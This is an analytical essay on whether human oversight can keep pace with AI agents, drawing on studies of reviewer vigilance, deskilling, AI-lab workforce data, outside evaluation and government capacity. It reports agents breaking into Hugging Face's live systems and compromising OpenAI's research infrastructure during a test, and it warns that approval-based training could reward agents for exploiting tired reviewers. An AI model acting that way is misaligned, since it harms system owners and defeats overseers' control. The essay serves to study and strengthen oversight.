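In one set of experiments, people working with an AI did better than either alone at identifying birds, but worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews. With birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

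*AutoAnalysis* (2026) found the average loss again with generative AI. The same three researchers had pointed out in *Confirmation bias* (2025) that the loss disappeared in the experiments from 2022–23, so it might have been specific to older systems. Across the 420 papers in *AutoAnalysis*, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, the combinations did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for this update, and the researchers checked only small samples, so it may contain errors. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the comparison can't establish that dividing the work was the cause.

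As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more human reviewers will lower accuracy, as those judging the hotel reviews did. They might still be worth having, because these experiments mostly measure average performance. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the AI on 50 small matters could more than make up for it by preventing one disaster.

### When errors become rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images similar to X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

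This can cancel out much of the benefit of better AI. If a share p of the work is faulty and the reviewer catches a share q of the faults, then

share of work with an unnoticed fault = p(1 − q).

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faults when they are common but only 50% when they are rare.

| Pieces of work | Faulty | Faults caught | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 900 of 1,000 | 100 |
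| 10,000 | 2% | 100 of 200 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 50 of 100 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 500 of 1,000 | 500 |

When the AI's fault rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer misses five times as large a share of the faults, so just as many get through. At 1%, the AI makes a tenth as many faults as it did at 10%, but the number that get through falls only by half. If the company then uses the AI to produce ten times as much work, and hires enough equally attentive reviewers to read it all, five times as many faults get through as at the start.

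Reviewers may also decide that checking is not worth the effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés, some with AI recommendations. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with better AI read the résumés less carefully and performed worse than those with deliberately imperfect AI.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how AI's reliability affects the pay needed to motivate reviewers. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer paid for correct results can earn almost the full amount by approving everything. Suppose a reviewer considers the effort of catching a share e of the AI's errors equivalent to losing e²/2 dollars per task. To get half the errors caught, the company must pay $5 for each correct result when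 the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that no payment scheme based only on accuracy avoids the problem. For more complicated schemes, the minimum payment that can be proved necessary rises more slowly but still has no upper limit. The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, which is too pessimistic about many professionals. Still, a company that relies on conscientiousness gets expensive work for free and may not notice when reviewers stop doing it. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company might rationally give up on review or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

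### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they take certain actions. When people get too many requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. This differs from missing rare errors because the number of requests can wear people down even if many of the requests deserve attention.

Doctors have a similar problem with computer alerts. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that 112 primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. The study was observational, so visits with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians are also right to ignore many alerts. Sánchez describes a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts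 were false.

Giving reviewers more information can make their job harder. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes five cooperating agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, so a reviewer would have to read for about half an hour to check a single answer.

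### Does unaided skill decline?

Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. A researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin, and checking the output alone would not have caught the error.

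The researchers caught the mistake because they knew how to do the analysis themselves. For another task, one of them checked a graph by looking for the alternating movements of the left and right front legs that a walking fly makes. Someone who had only approved such graphs might not know to look for that pattern. This fieldwork is observational and does not track anyone's skills over time, but it shows what kind of knowledge reviewers could lose.

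The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that after four Polish centers began using AI in some colonoscopies, their doctors found fewer adenomas, a common type of precancerous growth, in those done without it. A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline after doctors stopped using AI.

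| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Observational, looking back at records | Planned in advance, but without a control group |
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Procedures without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| What doctors had to find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Success before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Success afterwards | 22.4%, while still using AI in other procedures | 30.0%, after AI was removed |

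The Polish result is hard to interpret. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that over-reliance on AI was probably part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025). But the patients or the season could have changed between the two three-month periods. The Hospitalist reports that the decline was larger at centers that had started with higher detection rates. That could mean that skilled doctors had more skill to lose, or that some of the high starting rates were due to chance.

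Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skill may fall while people use AI and recover once they stop, but their study doesn't rule out a small lasting loss. Success among the experienced doctors fell from 28.3% to 27.2%, which could easily be chance. The two studies give reason to monitor unaided skill, but they do not establish that AI causes lasting harm to it.

### Training future overseers

People who already have a skill can notice that they are losing it, but beginners may never acquire it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some described a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that using Claude may erode. One senior engineer could judge Claude's code because of years of programming "the hard way", and thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to learn the same judgment.

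People have traditionally learned the skills that supervision needs by doing junior work. The sailors Hutchins studied supervised jobs they had once done themselves, and law firm associates learn on routine cases. If AI does the routine work, an employer saves money now but may lack experts later. At Anthropic, juniors were asking senior colleagues fewer questions, and junior hiring has since fallen. In Henrich's model of culture, a skill declines when too few people learn it.

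AI can also teach. The engineer who missed juniors' questions also said that juniors now got better answers and learned faster. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. It is unclear whether the improvement lasted, but their skill did not fall. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later, although the study followed only six doctors.

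In colonoscopy, the AI marks a spot on a screen, and the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is. An agent that writes the whole program leaves the user much less to practice, so the encouraging results may not apply to junior programmers.

### Which remedies work?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", that current ways of building and using agents make this worse, and that developers should give overseers' mental needs the same priority as the agents' abilities. They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor agents that write confident, simplified summaries, which are even harder to check properly. This prediction is plausible because training for approval can reward agents for exploiting reviewers' weaknesses.

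They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions. Their case is stronger on attention, where experiments support it, than on lasting loss of skill.

Their remedies include making people form a view before they see the AI's, choosing more carefully which actions need approval, testing reviewers with planted errors, having people practice without AI, and rotating them between tasks. They would also stop people from approving outputs they benefit from, which Boeing's arrangement with the FAA failed to do.

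**Planted errors** have the best support. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short retraining sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. Their experiments suggested that people could still see rare targets but had become too ready to decide that nothing was there.

In theory, planting errors also solves the pay problem. In the earlier example, the company could plant errors in 5% of tasks and pay $10 for each one caught. The reviewer would again catch half of all errors, and the bonuses would average 25 cents per task no matter how reliable the AI became.

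Suppose planted errors also restored the reviewers' 90% catch rate. Adding 1,000 faulty pieces to 10,000 pieces of work with a fault rate of 1% would bring the overall fault rate back to 10%. Reviewers would have 10% more to read and would miss ten real faults instead of 50. But they might learn to recognize the planted errors, and someone has to keep those errors out of the finished work. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such tests for surveillance.

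The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends **practice without AI**, by analogy with pilots who regularly fly without the autopilot, but gives no evidence that this works. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane fairly well, even if they had rarely practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Overseers rely mostly on mental skills like these, so they probably need to practice diagnosing problems, not just doing the routine work by hand.

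Nobody knows how much practice is enough. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

required share = γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how fast people learn from its failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, the required share is 91% when the AI fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI, which would cancel most of the time saved. This is probably too pessimistic. The formula counts only what people learn from the AI's failures, but a radiologist can also learn from a scan that the AI would have read correctly. If both taught equally much, the required share would not depend on the AI's reliability.

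**Rotation** has weaker support. The Polish centers unintentionally came close to testing it when they introduced AI and randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it. Doctors kept switching between the two, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. In Norway, doctors worked without AI for a long period, and their detection rate was about the same as before. Longer periods without AI might therefore protect skills better than frequent switching, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

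**Fewer and better-chosen checks** worked in a large randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software estimated the cancer risk of each mammogram, and only the riskiest got two readers. According to Sánchez, reading work fell by 44%, while detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common than with normal reading. The trial did not test whether radiologists' skills changed.

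Companies could likewise have people approve only the agent actions that could do serious harm, such as deleting a database. But the Swedish software estimated risk for one well-understood task, and researchers could count the cancers it missed. A company that lets an agent decide which of its own actions are risky lacks that assurance.

### When is it safe to lose a skill?

People have let tools replace many skills without much harm. Most programmers no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, and few people do long division. One engineer at Anthropic admitted to losing coding skills but said, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another doubted that programming would ever return to how it was before AI.

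This argument works when the tool does a well-defined job and people can catch its mistakes without the lost skill. A calculator's maker can test it against known answers, and a user who expects about 500 will notice if it shows 50,000. Mathematicians can stop checking every line of a proof because Lean's kernel does it, but they still have to understand the theorem. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, which includes deciding how to do the task. An agent that chooses its own method can make mistakes that only someone who knows the right method would notice, as the fruit fly agent did.

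Losing a skill can also be acceptable for the work itself but harmful for oversight. In one randomized trial, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. That gain is larger than the six-point drop in doctors' unaided detection rate in Poland, so patients might still be better off as long as the AI is available and works well. But if a software update made the AI miss more adenomas, doctors who had lost skill would be less likely to catch the missed ones and realize that something was wrong.

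The engineer who no longer needed those coding skills also said they could come back if necessary. The Norwegian results make that plausible for people who once had a skill, but a new employee who has only approved an agent's code never had those skills to recover.

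## Is oversight keeping pace in AI companies and governments today?

Anthropic has published more data than any other company about how its employees work with AI agents, and OpenAI has published some, but both companies chose what to release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), outside researchers questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's October workforce study, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. The study contains charts and totals but no raw data, so nobody outside the company can reproduce its results.

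### How much work do agents do?

Wilmers and colleagues report in that study that by August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research organization, the ratio was 19 to one. Park (2026) explains the calculation in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study. For agent hours, the researchers counted only interactive sessions, which an employee starts directly, and any helper agents those sessions launched. They left out waits longer than 30 minutes. They calculated employee hours by multiplying headcount by 40 hours a week.

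The ratio may be too high, because many employees probably work more than 40 hours. But it omits agents that run on their own. When both kinds of agents are counted, agents overtook employees in March, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in its research organization in mid-August. Before June, the agents worked less in total than the people. The two companies may count agent time differently, so the figures don't show that Anthropic relies on agents six times as heavily as OpenAI does.

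Agent hours are only a rough guide to how much oversight is needed, because they don't account for error rates or stakes. The stakes seem to be rising. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. About 30,000 agents were running at once.

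People cannot watch that many agents directly. If each agent acts every ten seconds, together they take about 11 million actions an hour. If monitoring software refers one action in 10,000 to a person, and each referral takes three minutes to judge, 54 people must be on duty at all times. If a referral waits ten minutes for review, the agent will have taken 60 more actions, so a company could monitor every action and still respond too late.

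### Is human attention the bottleneck?

In Anthropic's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' output.

Idle time is weak evidence for this. A waiting agent costs very little, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Very different situations can also produce the same idle time. Suppose an employee has ten agents, each of which works for one minute and then needs 30 seconds of attention. Attending to all ten takes five minutes, so each agent works for one minute in five and is idle 80% of the time. An employee who has only one agent but is often in meetings could produce the same figure.

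An agent also sits idle while an employee carefully reads its work. If employees started approving everything at a glance, idle time would fall but oversight would get worse.

The time needed to read agents' output is better evidence. The researchers estimated it by converting the output into words, at 0.75 words per token (the unit in which language models produce text), and assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department, and the last column shows how much an employee could read in ten hours a week.

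| Department | Hours needed to read one employee's weekly agent output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2.4% |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers and researchers could not read all of the output even without sleeping. Much of it, such as an agent's notes on a file it has searched, probably doesn't need reading. But 250 words a minute is a reading speed for ordinary prose, and checking code takes longer.

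Employees therefore have to choose what to read, and the agents give them little help. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger. Management by exception works badly under these conditions because employees can't easily tell which problems need their attention.

### Amdahl's law

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck. It explains this with Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If only part of a process gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain. When review takes a share r of the original time and everything else becomes s times faster,

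total speedup = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s).

If review takes 20% of the time and cannot be sped up, the total speedup can never exceed five.

| Speedup of everything except review | Total speedup | Share of time then spent on review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 33% |
| 8 | 3.3 | 67% |
| 50 | 4.6 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 5 | 100% |

The law assumes that each piece of work gets as much review as before. A company that halves the review of each piece raises the limit from five to ten, so the temptation to cut review can be strong.

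In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers used to spend 20% of their time on review, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take 160% of their working hours. So they must be reading faster, reading less of the code or leaving more of the review to AI. The company's automated reviewer helps, but as described earlier, it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

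Writing eight times as much code can increase research output by much less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, writing code eight times faster doubles a researcher's total output only if coding originally took up at least 57% of the work. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, used several economic models and found that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output in all of them. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

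The bottleneck can also move outside the company. Within weeks, an Anthropic model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, faster than the people responsible for that software could fix them.

### More managing and fewer beginners

Anthropic's employees have responded by spending more of their effort on "meta-work", organizing and checking agents' work instead of doing the work themselves. Meta-work rose from 10% of Claude sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22% in the spring of 2026. These figures come from an automated classifier that labeled 2,000 one-line summaries of chats as meta-work or not. The 22% is a share of sessions, though some news reports described it as a share of employees' time.

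Only part of this is oversight. Having one agent review another's work or building a dashboard to monitor agents counts, but writing reusable instructions for Claude mostly helps agents produce more. AI also does some of the checking, so the figure doesn't measure how much human attention the work received.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of this increase comes from the company's growth, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage anyone. They may be using the time to decide what agents should do, which is the part of oversight that scales best.

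Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. In an April survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. The junior share of nontechnical hires barely changed.

These are proportions of staff at a company that tripled in size within a year. If its technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors doubled, so Anthropic itself may not run short of experienced reviewers. The risk is greater for companies that cut junior hiring without growing. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies may not be typical, but the pattern is not limited to AI developers.

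### Are defects getting through?

The October study also comes closest to measuring how much oversight was achieved. The researchers compared code written by agents with code that the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They looked at deletions within 90 days and at other signs of trouble, such as tests that pass only sometimes. Employees later deleted or reversed both kinds of code about equally often.

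This is good news about the quality of agents' code, but it is weaker evidence about oversight, because people don't reverse a flawed change unless they notice the flaw. If employees now review all code less carefully, flaws in both kinds of code will stay in place, and the comparison will still show no difference. The study would provide better evidence about oversight if it compared closely reviewed code with code that people had barely read.

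People are also stepping in less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, employees' interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests that Claude needed less correction, but the drop could also mean that employees were looking less closely. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

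At OpenAI, people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so success on these long tasks often depended on someone paying attention.

In one of the more serious failures, a group of agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and expanded monitoring. OpenAI used its authority to stop work, but its limits and monitoring had not prevented the damage.

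### Comparing growth rates

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's agent Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, helps show how fast output per person is growing. Together with Anthropic's figures, it allows a rough comparison between that growth and the growth of staff and supervisory effort. A commit is a saved change to code, and GitHub is the platform where most of the world's software is built.

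| What grew | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI output of the median OpenAI researcher | over 50 times in seven months | 1.2 months |
| AI output of the median OpenAI legal employee | 13 times in seven months | 1.9 months |
| Commits per Anthropic engineer | 5 times in six months | 2.6 months |
| Commits on GitHub | 14 times in about a year | about 3 months |
| Meta-work's share of Claude sessions at Anthropic | 2.2 times in about six months | about 5 months |
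| Anthropic's workforce | 3 times in a year | 7.6 months |

All four measures of output doubled in much less than the six months assumed in the first section's illustration. Three of them are measured per person, so hiring does not offset their growth. If an Anthropic engineer gives commits the same total attention as six months earlier, each commit gets only a fifth as much. Meta-work grew too, but its share of sessions has already reached 22%, so it can double only twice more.

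These figures probably overstate the growth in oversight demand. Agents may split the same work into more commits or write at greater length, and a more reliable agent needs less checking per commit. The oversight gap at Anthropic would have stayed constant only if the attention each commit needs fell about as fast as commits per engineer rose. The similar rates of deletion and reversal are consistent with that but don't establish it, and it is less likely because people now delegate harder tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who requested a task that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

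### What an outside evaluator could see

Companies' reports about themselves are easier to trust if an outsider has checked them. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data. METR took no payment.

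METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, was a 1.9-fold speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The speedup may not extend to tasks where success is hard to define.

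According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Human attention may limit how much agents produce, but it has not stopped Anthropic's models from improving faster.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge which is best.

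Even so, METR's access made a difference. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called a speedup above a factor of two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

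METR (2026) had been more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organizations the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. This would add to oversight capacity, but the access depends on Anthropic's continued consent.

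### What governments can do

A government agency could examine confidential evidence without publishing it, and the law could require companies to give it access. Three agencies do most of the government technical work on advanced AI in Europe and the United States. Their published resources were small in 2024 and 2025, though they may have grown since.

| Agency | Resources | Powers over AI developers |
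|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff and an initial budget of €46.5 million | Can demand documents and test models; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue since August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year | None; developers give access voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 | None; developers sign voluntary agreements |

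The EU's office has the strongest powers, but only some of its staff supervise developers, while others fund research and promote the use of AI. The British institute has more technical experience and tested over 30 advanced models in its first two years. It can publish its findings but cannot order a company to fix the problems it finds. The American center also depends on companies' cooperation and has much less money.

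The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI the most each consume more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That comes to more than $1.75 million per person over 250 working days. Six of these researchers use more in a year than the American center's predecessor received in annual funding.

Laws that require human oversight mostly cover decisions about members of the public. Since 2018, EU data protection law has generally given people the right to have a human intervene when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match from a remote facial recognition system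 before anyone acts on it.

The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

These rules mostly leave out agents that write code or run experiments inside an AI company. The act does not list such work as a high-risk use, and it largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. Developers of the most capable general models have other duties, including assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses internal use more directly. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A fine of that size would not deter a company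 that saves $10 million by skipping an assessment, even if the company were certain to be caught.

Legislation has also moved more slowly than agents' work has grown. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models more than five years later.

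## Does the history of human capability show that people can supervise advanced AI?

The figures from AI companies cover less than two years. The optimistic argument about oversight draws on ten thousand, and it has four premises:

1. Human power grew through knowledge, tools and institutions, with little change in the brain.
2. Supervising AI is a power of the same kind, so it can grow in the same way.
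3. AI adds to the supervisors' tools.
4. Their ability to supervise can grow fast enough.

The evidence on cultural growth supports the first premise well for the last few hundred generations. The second is harder to judge, because human capability grew much more in some areas than in others. Astronomers can predict an eclipse years ahead to within seconds, but economists still miss most recessions, although both professions have universities, data and computers. One difference is that people react to economic forecasts and to the policies based on them, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on it. Supervising AI may be more like economics in this respect, with the AI reacting to how it is supervised.

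### The normal-technology view

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the strongest statement of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that the important thing about a technology is how much power it gives someone to change their environment, and that intelligence is a poor measure of that power. One of their headings reads "Human ability is not constrained by biology." Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better knowledge and tools. In this sense, people today are already "superintelligent" compared with those who lived before technology.

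AI then counts as one more human tool. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

They prefer audits, monitoring that calls a person only when necessary, automatic shutdown at preset thresholds, minimal access rights and actions that people can reverse. If a person had to approve every action, that person would either approve them without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. They add that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones, and they predict that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. The rise of "meta-work" at Anthropic fits that prediction.

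The argument's weak point is its comparison of AI alone with people using AI. People using AI can always match it by copying its answer, and in chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than that. But someone who only copies the answer isn't overseeing the AI. The same problem appeared in other tasks in the experiments on human-AI teams. When the AI performed better than the person, adding the person usually lowered accuracy.

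Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few important tasks resemble chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected for accurate forecasts, so humans are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that forecasting skill comes from data, training and tools, which can all improve.

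That explains why modern forecasters beat ancient ones, but not why a machine with the same data and training could not beat both. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Alexander helped write, argues that large differences in intelligence, like that between Mozart and a tree shrew, matter even if small ones, like that between Mozart and Einstein, are hard to define.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) revised the normal-technology position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called advanced AI transformative and said they expected it to keep improving quickly, though they still think human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. They also now want to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was nowhere close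 to this, but admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened.

Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They also say that institutions need serious reform and that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defense. On this view, institutions can adapt to AI, but people have to reform them and may fail to do so.

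### Collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described something similar in *Superintelligence* (2014). A mind could surpass ours by being faster or better, but many ordinary minds could also form a "collective superintelligence" if together they far outperformed any existing system across many fields. Bostrom noted that the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so humanity today might nearly qualify by the standards of that time. He also imagined an Earth with a million times today's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would be alive at once.

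Bostrom expected a collective superintelligence to do best on problems that people can split into parts, and warned that it would not necessarily be wise. Oversight includes choosing what to build, and a society can get much better at building things without getting better at making that choice. His definition also covers machines, so Anthropic's 30,000 agents could become part of a collective superintelligence as easily as 30,000 people could.

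### Does capability lie in minds or in what they have learned?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, on a blog they shared, whether a small AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued that a modest change in brain design separates people from chimpanzees, yet only people have gone to the moon. A better design for an artificial mind might therefore give a small project a large lead. Hanson argued that most capability consists of a vast number of separate facts and techniques that many people discover and share. In his view, no single project could get far ahead, because it would still need what everyone else was learning.

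If Hanson is right, supervisors can learn much of what AI systems know, and many systems of similar ability can check one another. But if Yudkowsky is right that a better mind could get more out of the same knowledge, supervisors might not be able to follow its reasoning even if they were better organized.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed the best human players within days, without studying any human games. This is evidence against the need for knowledge inherited from people, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn by playing against itself. Language models learned from vast amounts of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. However, a handful of companies built the best ones with a fairly general method, which is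 closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

Human history cannot settle the question, because people's knowledge changed enormously over the last 10,000 years while their brains stayed nearly the same. The record shows how much knowledge can do for a human mind, but not what a different mind could do with the same knowledge. Speed alone might matter a great deal. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calculates that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed 1,000 transistor operations for each signal from a neuron. Such an AI would do a year's thinking in less than an hour. The supplement presents this as an illustration, not a forecast.

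Some people who think capability lies mainly in minds want to improve human minds. In *biointelligence explosion*, David Pearce argues that genetic changes can build on one another, whereas the effects of drugs wear off. Yudkowsky supports enhancing human intelligence so that smarter researchers can work out how to make AI safe, but he wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI in the meantime. Without a halt, genetically enhanced children would grow up too late to help.

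### AI systems inherit culture too

AI and its supervisors can both draw on human culture. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarizes work by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) on "machine culture", in which machines produce new ideas, pass them on and select which ones spread. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that recommendation systems affect who learns from whom.

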